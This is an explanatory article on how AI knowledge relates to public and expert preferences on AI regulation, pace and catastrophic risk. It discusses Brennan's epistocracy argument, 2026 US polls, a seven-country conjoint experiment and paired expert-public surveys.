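# How better-informed and less-informed publics differ in AI policy preferences

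## The question, and what counts as being informed about AI

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers what the public wants governments and companies to do about it: how strictly to regulate AI, how fast to develop it, and how seriously to take the possibility that it causes a catastrophe. Pollsters have asked Americans about all three since at least 2023. There is less research on whether people who know more about AI want different policies from people who know less.

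The answer matters to policymakers, who would like to know whether today's majorities will hold as more people learn about AI. It also matters to defenders of epistocracy, a family of political arrangements that give more power to people judged more knowledgeable. They assume that informed citizens choose better policies than uninformed ones, which cannot be true of AI policy if both groups want the same policies.

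The public and the people who build AI seem to want different policies. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast. Many of the people who build it have been keener to press on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a "divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion" in a similar poll in 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The contrast has since become less clear. Even leaders of the companies that develop the most advanced models now call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But a few chief executives are a poor guide to what the engineers think, so the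 difference still needs explaining. The public may worry because it knows too little, or the builders may be hopeful for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as their salaries.

### The argument for giving the knowledgeable more say

The best-known recent defence of epistocracy comes from a philosopher at Georgetown University. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argued that citizens have a right to competent government, much as defendants have a right to a fair trial, and that democracy too often fails to provide it. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

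1. People who hold political power over others should exercise it competently.
2. Knowledge improves political judgement.
3. Some citizens know far more than others.
4. So political power should, to some degree, follow knowledge.

The first premise rests on an analogy from Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). If jurors pay no attention during a trial and convict anyway, they wrong the defendant even if he is guilty, because they put his liberty at risk without taking care over the decision. Brennan holds voters to the same standard because they also impose high-stakes decisions on people who cannot opt out of them.

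For the other two premises he relies on survey research and on incentives. Writing in the Los Angeles Times (2016), he pointed to sixty years of studies finding that the typical voter does not know basic facts, such as whether unemployment is rising. He blames incentives rather than schools or stupidity, because a single vote almost never changes a result and so a voter has little reason to study. Someone offered $10 million for passing an introductory economics exam would probably learn economics, but she would not bother for a one in 100 million chance of the same prize. He also claimed that ignorance changes what people ask for. For example, high-information voters tend to support free trade, whatever their race, income or gender, while low-information voters tend to oppose it.

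Step 4 is more modest than it sounds, because Brennan argued in the 2011 paper that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that expertise entitles them to rule. This leaves open who should govern among the competent. He also warned against confusing epistocracy with technocracy, in which small panels of expert officials run policy. The schemes he described in the newspaper keep power widely spread. One gives extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another, the "enfranchisement lottery", picks 10,000 citizens at random just before an election and lets only them vote, after they complete an exercise that builds their competence. In a third, the "simulated oracle", everyone states their policy preferences, takes a knowledge test and gives their demographic details, and statisticians use the data to work out what the same population would want if it were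 better informed.

Opinion data cannot test premise 1, which is a moral claim. They can measure premise 3, but few people dispute it. They are most useful for premise 2, though they can test only half of it. Surveys and experiments can show whether knowledge changes what people want from AI policy. If it does not, shifting voting power towards knowledgeable people would not change AI policy, and so could not improve it. (The jury argument would still hold, since under it careless decisions are wrong even when they turn out right.) If knowledge does change preferences, somebody still has to show that the new preferences are better, which polls cannot do. Philosophers have other objections to the argument, several of them to its last step.

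### What researchers measure when they measure knowledge

Brennan's tests would ask which party controls Congress or what the unemployment rate is, and a citizen could answer every question correctly while knowing nothing about AI. So anyone who applies his argument to AI policy has to decide which knowledge counts. Researchers have used at least six measures. In the table below, the wording for self-rated knowledge and use of AI tools follows the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults. The other items are illustrations.

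| Kind of knowledge | What it captures | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | Performance on questions with right and wrong answers | True or false: a chatbot copies each of its replies from a stored list. |
| Self-rated knowledge | How much people say they know or have heard | How much have you heard, read or seen about AI? |
| Use of AI tools | Hands-on experience | How often did you use AI in the past month? |
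| General education | Years of schooling or qualifications, in any subject | What is the highest qualification you hold? |
| Professional work on AI | Occupation or publication record | Have you published at a machine-learning conference in the past two years? |
| Safety literacy | Familiarity with research on catastrophic risk and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | Why might AI systems with very different goals all resist shutdown? |

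These measures overlap less than one might expect. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a right-or-wrong test called the AI Competency Objective Scale, reports that earlier research often found a weak correlation, or none, between what people know and what they think they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which pools results from earlier studies, also reports limited alignment between the two, although it defends self-ratings as a measure of confidence. Someone who says she has heard a great deal about AI may have read technical papers or just alarming headlines.

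Self-ratings are also unstable. The Annenberg researchers interviewed most of the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on how much they had heard about AI correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of the inconsistency must reflect real change, but probably not all of it. Hearing about AI also doesn't imply using it. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

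Whether informed people appear more or less favourable to AI can depend on how a study measures knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, against 54% of non-users. If use counts as knowledge, the informed appear more favourable. But *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with less AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI, in part because they were more likely to see it as magical. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because receptivity and expected impact are different outcomes. Neither outcome is a view about policy.

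General education is the crudest of the six measures of being informed about AI, because a lawyer with two degrees may not know how a language model works. Education can still matter separately from AI knowledge. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the two as separate characteristics and finds that support for regulating AI rises with each.

Professional experience in AI is easily mistaken for knowledge of AI safety research. An engineer who makes image generators run faster is an AI expert by any ordinary sampling rule, but she may never have read a paper on alignment. A policy analyst may have read dozens of these papers without being able to train a model. To interpret how worried surveyed "AI experts" are about extinction, a reader needs to know which of these two kinds of people the researchers mostly sampled.

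### Three policy questions that need separate answers

"Caution" about AI can mean a preference for stricter regulation, for slower development, or for giving catastrophic risk a higher priority. People combine these preferences in different ways.

The Annenberg researchers asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Answers depend on what respondents believe the government already does. Two people who want identical rules will answer differently if only one of them thinks those rules are already in force, so knowledge of the law could matter more here than knowledge of the technology. Similarly, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) notes that some people support legal restrictions in principle but regard current efforts as inadequate or excessive.

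Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports one of the standard questions about the pace of AI, with "too quickly", "too slowly" and "at about the right pace" as the choices. These questions measure opinions about speed, so a respondent who picks "too quickly" doesn't necessarily want a law to slow AI down.

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that AI causes mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Some pollsters ask whether this could happen, while others ask how much priority it deserves, which is a very different question. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say that it could happen, but might either rank it below job losses or find that chance intolerable.

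A nurse who has watched a diagnostic tool miss obvious cases might want the government to test and license medical AI, but also want better tools soon and find talk of extinction far-fetched. She would be cautious only about regulation. Someone who works in machine learning might fear extinction a good deal but oppose an American slowdown because he expects China to take the lead. The Los Angeles Times gives the same reason for President Trump's resistance to slowing down.

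Real respondents also hold some of these views without the others. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a survey of 1,001 people by the polling firm YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. It covered all three subjects: 72% preferred to slow AI development, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, and 86% believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. By subtraction, at least 16% wanted a slowdown without supporting the agency, and at least 14% thought a catastrophe possible without preferring a slowdown. The true shares could be much higher.

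Knowledge gaps also vary in size by question. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users and non-users were 25 points apart on whether AI would harm the country, but 8 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate it (63% against 71%). The sample included only 253 non-users, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

### Why a gap does not show that knowledge caused it

If the people who know most about AI want stricter regulation than everyone else, learning about AI may have changed their minds. But they probably also differ from other people in age, income, gender and party, and any of these traits could be a confounder, meaning that it affects both how much people know about AI and which policies they want.

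The Annenberg figures show how party can confound the relationship between hearing about AI and supporting regulation. Among Democrats, 81% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 80% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Among Republicans, the figures were 72% and 58%. Even if hearing about AI had no effect on anyone's opinion, the people who had heard more would include a larger share of Democrats. Based on the survey's unweighted counts of the two parties, that alone would make them nearly 3 points more likely to say "too little". Age can mislead in a similar way. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those over 65, and more of them expected it to do harm (47% against 30%), so a simple comparison could overstate how much information alarms people.

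A second difficulty is self-selection, which is worst for professionals. People who find AI threatening are less likely to apply for jobs in the field, and those who come to see it that way may leave. A survey of AI engineers therefore reaches many people who were hopeful about AI before they entered the field and who now earn their living from it. Selection probably has the opposite effect on safety literacy, because people who already fear a catastrophe have the most reason to read about one.

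People's opinions about AI can also lead them to learn more about it, which researchers call reverse causation. A worried father reads everything he can find about chatbots, and an enthusiast tries every new tool the week it comes out. Both will score as well informed because of attitudes they already held.

Study designs differ in how much of this they rule out. On that test alone, from strongest to weakest, they rank roughly as follows:

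1. Randomised information experiments. Researchers pick by lot who reads some information about AI and who does not. Chance evens out party, age and temperament between the groups, including traits that nobody thought to measure, so a difference in opinion afterwards that is too large for chance must come from the information. The drawback is that a few paragraphs on a screen do not make anyone knowledgeable, and whoever writes the paragraphs decides what goes into them.

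2. Deliberative polls. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them, questions experts and then answers again. People learn far more this way than from a few paragraphs. If the organisers also set aside a control group by lot, the design handles confounding about as well as an experiment does, though it cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation. Without a control group, events in the news could explain the change. Brennan's enfranchisement lottery would put voters through something similar.

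3. Panel surveys, in which researchers return to the same people, as the Annenberg researchers did with 1,241 of theirs. Comparing each person with her earlier self removes the influence of traits that stay fixed. It does not settle whether the knowledge or the opinion moved first.

4. Simulated informed opinion, also called enlightened preferences. Statisticians estimate what a public would want if everyone had high knowledge and kept their other traits, which is how the simulated oracle would work. The method can adjust only for traits that the survey recorded, and reverse causation gets through untouched.

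5. Simple comparisons between more and less knowledgeable people, whether among the public or among AI experts. These adjust for nothing.

6. Paired surveys, which put the same questions to experts and to the public. They measure the size of the gap well, but the two groups differ in income, gender, schooling and career choice all at once, so the cause of the gap is anyone's guess.

This list excludes national polls that report only overall results, because they don't compare better-informed people with less-informed people. But a poll of a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, is better than an experiment on volunteers for finding out what a country's public wants.

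## What national polls show the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most want more regulation of it. Only about a third see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. These results are the baseline for comparison with better-informed people.

### American opinion in 2026

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from NORC's probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64% said AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said the pace was about right, and Labow reports that 8% said it was too slow. Pew's 2026 report also found that roughly two-thirds said "too quickly", so the result doesn't seem to depend on one pollster's wording.

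CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, while more wanted to slow it down. Most respondents also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. The country probably could not slow AI down and stay ahead in this way unless China slowed down too.

The majorities for regulation are about as large as those for a slower pace. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the same survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want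 More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found 66% in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent.

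It is harder to say how seriously the public takes catastrophic risk. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People could give that answer because they fear a machine takeover or because they want a doctor to check every diagnosis. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked directly about human extinction in a poll published in October, and 33% saw a high risk of it from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%).

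Democrats gave the more worried answer on every question in the table below, but Republicans often gave it too.

| Answer | Source | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
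| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

President Trump has argued against slowing AI down and has called warnings about it a "hoax", but more than half of his party's supporters say AI is developing too fast, and most want more regulation. On these questions, Republicans are closer to Democrats than to the president. Opinion on AI may still become more partisan, as it has on other issues once party leaders took opposite sides.

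Americans want AI regulated, but many don't trust politicians to do it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, from outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate it, a preference closer to technocracy than to epistocracy.

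### An experiment that makes people choose

Ordinary polls let respondents say that both safety and innovation are very important without choosing between them. Political scientists often use conjoint experiments to find out which of two goals people would give up. They show respondents pairs of packages whose features vary at random, ask them to choose one from each pair, and use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

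Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran one on AI regulation for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features with two possible values:

- its purpose, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
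- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- where the rules would apply, either nationally or internationally

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. One pair might include national safety rules written by governments and international innovation rules written by firms. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

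A single choice reveals little about which feature mattered, because a respondent might have picked a proposal for its purpose, its authors or its reach. But a computer assigned these features at random, so across thousands of pairs the safety proposals had the same mix of authors and reach as the innovation proposals. If respondents chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must have been the reason.

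Respondents did choose them more often, by 12.5 percentage points. The other two features mattered much less. Respondents favored proposals from governments over those from technology firms by 2.9 points, and international rules over national ones by the same amount. The next table gives the differences by country. A negative number means respondents preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

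| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Support for AI regulation doesn't show what people want the regulation to do. Before the experiment, respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale, and the Chinese average of 5.59 was the highest of the seven countries. Yet Chinese respondents showed almost no preference for safety over innovation. They seem to want the state to regulate AI without wanting it to favour caution. Americans, who averaged 5.40, clearly preferred safety.

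The 12.5-point figure is also easy to misread as the size of a majority. In about 43% of pairs, the two proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, the figure implies that respondents picked safety over innovation about 61% of the time. That could mean nearly everyone leans a little towards safety, or equally that about a fifth of people always choose safety while the rest ignore the purpose. The average alone doesn't show which is true, and a government would have reason to respond differently to each.

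Preferences on the other two features, who would write the rules and how far the rules would reach, look weak. Respondents chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so the order influenced them more than either feature did. Random assignment stops the order from biasing the results, but its influence suggests that many people did not think hard. The preference for government over firms was also smaller in the first of the three areas that respondents saw, where the published estimates imply it was close to zero. One reason may be that respondents could choose only between governments and technology firms. If Americans most trust independent experts to regulate AI, the regulator they would have picked was not an option.

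About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably made the measured effect smaller. The sampling is a more serious limit. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited through online panels rather than drawing a probability sample, and in several countries these panels reached too few people with little schooling. Respondents also had no option to leave AI unregulated. The experiment is good evidence that people in most of these countries want regulation to aim at safety, but it did not cover how fast AI should develop or how likely a catastrophe is.

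### Opinion as awareness grew

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, a Morning Consult poll found that 71% of Americans backed national regulation of AI, while many respondents admitted knowing little about the subject. This figure isn't comparable with those for 2026 because the questions were worded differently. But it shows that a large majority can favour regulation without knowing much about AI.

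Pew Research Center is one of the few pollsters that have repeated the same question for long enough to show a trend. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fewer than four in ten chose "more concerned" in 2021 and 2022. The share jumped to just over half in 2023 and has stayed near there. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a rise small enough to be chance. In the latest survey of 3,488 adults, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

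Local politicians' views shifted at about the same time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials in American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 a year later, about six months after its release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative. By 2023, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one.

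Public awareness of AI grew sharply over the same months, but there are several reasons not to conclude that people became worried because they learned about AI.

AI itself changed between the two surveys. Even a perfectly informed official might have seen no need to regulate the systems of early 2022 but wanted to regulate the far more capable ones of 2023. Supporting the epistocratic argument requires comparing people who know more with people who know less about the same technology at the same time.

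Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out the influence of other events in 2022 and 2023. Prominent people issued warnings, and members of Congress introduced about twice as many AI bills as in the year before. An official could have responded to any of this without understanding AI better. Republicans may have moved further than Democrats because they learned more, because leaders they trusted changed their tone, or because Democrats were already at 75% and had less room to rise.

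Poll totals also don't show who changed. Suppose students start using chatbots and learn a lot about them but stay calm, while their grandparents see a few alarming headlines and start to worry. A pollster would record a rise in both awareness and concern, even though the people who learned the most did not become more concerned.

The timing of changes in opinion doesn't fit the idea that each new fact about AI makes people more worried either. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of public opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites surveys in which American support for regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It also reports that awareness and use of AI rose steadily up to the time of the review. Yet concern in the Pew series jumped once, between 2022 and 2023, and then levelled off.

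Demand for regulation may still have kept rising. Navigator Research found it six points higher in October 2026 than in December 2025. This is compatible with the flat level of concern in Pew's polls, because people can stay equally worried while losing confidence that companies or existing laws will deal with the problem.

### How firm the answers are

The broad direction of American opinion on AI is well established, since different pollsters keep finding it, but the exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the answers that pollsters offer. Three polls asked questions that all seem to measure pessimism about AI. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, 57% said bad. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 52% said they were mainly concerned. In the Annenberg survey, 42% expected a negative effect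 over ten years, while another 41% expected an effect that was neither positive nor negative. The three questions also differ in subject, but some of the 57% probably had mixed feelings and no option to say so.

Small changes in wording can matter even more on catastrophic risk. In the 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 86% believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. In October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. The first question asked only about possibility, and a catastrophic event can fall far short of extinction, so the lower figure doesn't show that fear has collapsed. An advocate could quote the first figure to show that the public is alarmed or the second to show that it is calm.

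Support for a specific policy can also shift considerably. Dreksler and colleagues list two polls from 2023 about a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. In January, Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% against. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour, but that figure includes people who only leaned towards support, which could account for part of the difference. Opinion may also have moved in the three months between the polls, which included the release of GPT-4.

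Some respondents agree with almost any statement in a poll, a habit called acquiescence or agreement bias. Two YouGov polls for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023 suggest how much this might matter. In one, voters were asked to agree or disagree that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry, and 82% agreed. In the other, voters saw an argument for government regulation and an argument for self-regulation, and 57% chose government, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure. Agreement bias may not explain the whole 25-point difference between the majorities, because the questions aren't equivalent and someone can distrust both executives and politicians.

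Agreement bias cannot explain the basic support for regulation, though. In a 2022 survey across many countries, also in the review, researchers asked whether people agreed that AI regulation is *not* needed. A habit of agreeing would have produced opposition to regulation, but 71% disagreed and only 17% agreed. Respondents also preferred safety in the conjoint experiment, where they had no statement to agree with.

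Many people have no settled view, and some polls record this better than others. In 2023, about a quarter of British respondents said they didn't know whether their government was doing enough to regulate AI, when given that option. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers about pace add up to 99%, so hardly anyone declined to choose. Americans are probably not that much surer of their opinions than the British, so some of those who picked "too fast" or "about right" were probably guessing. New information might change their answers most easily.

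Even elected officials are often unsure about AI. Between 20% and 26% of the local officials answered "don't know" to questions about its effect on inequality, discrimination and international conflict. 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI today, and 30% said they would. A majority across the two surveys also supported regulation, so at least some officials wanted the government to regulate a technology they felt unprepared to make decisions about. This can be reasonable, because people who can't judge whether a technology is safe have good reason to want someone qualified to check it.

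Trade-off questions are a harder test of how firm opinions are. The Fox News pollsters asked voters to weigh protecting the public interest against promoting innovation, and most put the public interest first. Together with the conjoint results, this suggests that people still prefer safety when it means less innovation. The evidence on competition with China is weaker. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China was a highly important goal for AI policy, well behind human control and protecting workers. But respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them. The people in the CBS News survey who wanted both a slowdown and a lead over China may have imagined both countries slowing down, or they may not have noticed the conflict. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want to slow down if China did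 not.

Dreksler and colleagues make a similar complaint about the field: surveys seldom include information about a policy's cost or feasibility. They also found that many researchers assume respondents are familiar with AI instead of checking. Sampling is another weakness. Of the 112 studies whose methods they could classify, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or any other adjustment to make them resemble the population. The main 2026 polls, from AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg, all use probability-based panels, which is a good reason to give them more weight than most of the academic literature.

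Finally, people may sincerely hold a preference that matters little to them. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it behind issues such as inflation and the economy. A voter who wants AI to slow down but chooses her candidate based on grocery prices gives politicians little reason to act on AI. She has probably also thought less about AI than about her shopping bill, and might change her mind if she thought about it more.

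AI became more prominent before the midterm elections. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, iDNES.cz's Czech account of the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, says that AI and data centres had become major themes in close races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. About two-thirds of Americans in that poll opposed building new data centres. This opposition is weak evidence about the three policy questions, because someone can object to a data centre near her home without having a view on how fast AI should develop.

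## Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, and they are less inclined to slow it down. Yet they are almost as likely as the public to worry about weak regulation. These results come from paired surveys, so they show the size of the gap but not its cause.

### Who the researchers counted as experts

The largest of these surveys comes from Pew Research Center. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) wrote to people living in the United States who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered machine learning, business, government and ethics. About 12% of the experts replied. Of these, 74% were men, half were Asian, 86% had a postgraduate education and 40% were still students. Two-thirds worked at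 universities and about a fifth at companies, so the results represent academics better than engineers in industry.

Other researchers chose their experts differently. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three top machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for about ten minutes of their time. Only 118 finished the survey. People who accept such an offer may be more worried about AI than those who ignore it, or less, and nobody knows which. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, also surveyed authors from leading AI venues and got 582 of them. (This is separate from the review of opinion polls that Dreksler led.)

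For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) invited about 450 academics, including some of their own collaborators, to take their survey and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. They used answers from 119 experts, of whom 77 were from Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

Two teams used a looser definition of "expert". In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. Most already worked in software or computer science, but only 12% worked directly on AI. MITRE (2023), an American research organisation, reported the answers of 200 "tech experts", meaning people who work in technology, follow news about it, go to its conferences and belong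 to its associations.

| Survey | Date | Public sample | Expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | August to October 2024 | 5,410 US adults, probability sample | 1,013 conference authors and presenters |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults, nationally representative | 582 AI researchers |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | October 2023 | 396 US registered voters, online panel | 118 machine-learning authors |
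| MITRE | November 2022 | 2,050 US adults, online | 200 technology workers |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | April to May 2021 | 3,524 US adults, online quotas | 425 master's students |
| Brauner and colleagues | Published 2025 | 1,100 German adults, online panel | 119 academics |

None of the six teams selected people for safety literacy, so these surveys provide little information about the views of people who have studied catastrophic risk. The American interviews are also at least two years old, and experts may have changed their minds since, as some chief executives have.

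### Where experts are far more hopeful

In the Pew surveys, the gap between experts and the public depends heavily on the question. The table gives the share of each group who chose the answer shown.

| Answer | Public | Experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% | 57 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
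| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 39 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% | 36 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% | 31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% | 25 |
| AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 4 |
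| Regulation will not go far enough | about 60% | 56% | about 4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Experts and the public disagree most about what AI will do for people, and barely disagree about its errors and biases or about whether the government will regulate it enough. The experts' optimism therefore depends on the topic. Only about one in ten of them expect AI to be good for elections, the same share as among the public.

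When McClain and colleagues asked about jobs in general, the public was much more pessimistic than experts. A third of experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, and 19% expected more jobs. This gap is hard to interpret because experts have a higher opinion of what AI can do. For example, 51% of experts think AI would already drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public. Accordingly, 62% of experts expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts are also more pessimistic about jobs for lawyers, while the two groups agree almost exactly on cashiers and journalists.

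Experts probably assume that new jobs will replace many of the lost ones. They may be right, but that is a judgement about economics rather than AI. Someone who builds vision systems is worth listening to on whether a truck can drive itself, but has no special authority on where the drivers will work afterwards.

Uncertainty explains little of the gap between experts and the public on AI's benefits. When asked whether AI would help or harm them personally, 33% of the public were unsure, compared with 9% of experts. Excluding those who were unsure, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit, which narrows the gap from 52 points to 48.

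The difference in hopefulness also existed before ChatGPT. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they supported using AI. The master's students scored 1.17 points higher than the public, and 0.82 points higher on the belief that AI would benefit society. In MITRE's survey, which ended a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, 79% of tech experts and 48% of the public were willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks.

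Self-interest could explain why people who earn their living from AI think well of it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing applications. The students were much more positive than the public about self-driving cars and automating work, both of which offer large commercial opportunities. But they rated recommendation systems, which choose the news and products that people see online, as slightly less good for society than the public did, even though the technology industry has a large commercial interest in those systems too. This suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because the difference was only 0.16 points and few of the students worked on AI.

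### How fast to go, and how bad it could get

Of the six teams, only Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked both groups directly how fast AI should develop. They did so in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so their results describe past opinion more than current opinion.

Each respondent considered 18 risks from advanced AI, ranging from biased hiring and lost privacy to terrorist weapons, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. For each risk, they used sliders to rate how likely it was in the next decade or two and how large its impact would be, from negligible to catastrophic. Then they answered two questions about policy.

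Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the machine-learning authors did. The gap in impact was about twice the gap in likelihood (0.65 against 0.31 on the study's statistical scale). Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical risks but would do far more damage. Voters still gave existential risks a higher probability than the machine-learning authors did, and were especially worried about misuse by terrorists.

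Respondents could choose to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters favoured slowing down more than the authors did, and the authors were more willing to maintain or accelerate the pace. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 56, df = 3). If the test used all 514 respondents, the association between group and answer was moderate, at about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

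Three features of the survey make this gap less informative than it seems:

- The question was "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", but every answer was about speed. An expert who wanted to manage the risks through testing and licences had to pick a pace anyway, and might well have chosen the current one.
- Everyone had just considered 18 disasters. That may have made both groups more cautious than they normally are. If the list was newer to the voters than to the authors, it probably moved the voters more.
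- The voters were American, while the authors came from all over the world. A group that included many people from China and India, where Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no preference for safety over innovation, could look less cautious than American voters even if expertise had no effect.

Other surveys also found that the public was more worried about severe harm. In Pew's survey, 46% of experts thought it unlikely that AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, compared with 18% of the public. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the German public thought it more likely than academics did that AI will destroy humanity. Pew's "major harm" could mean much less than a catastrophe, but the public was more worried than the experts in three surveys that differ in date, wording and country.

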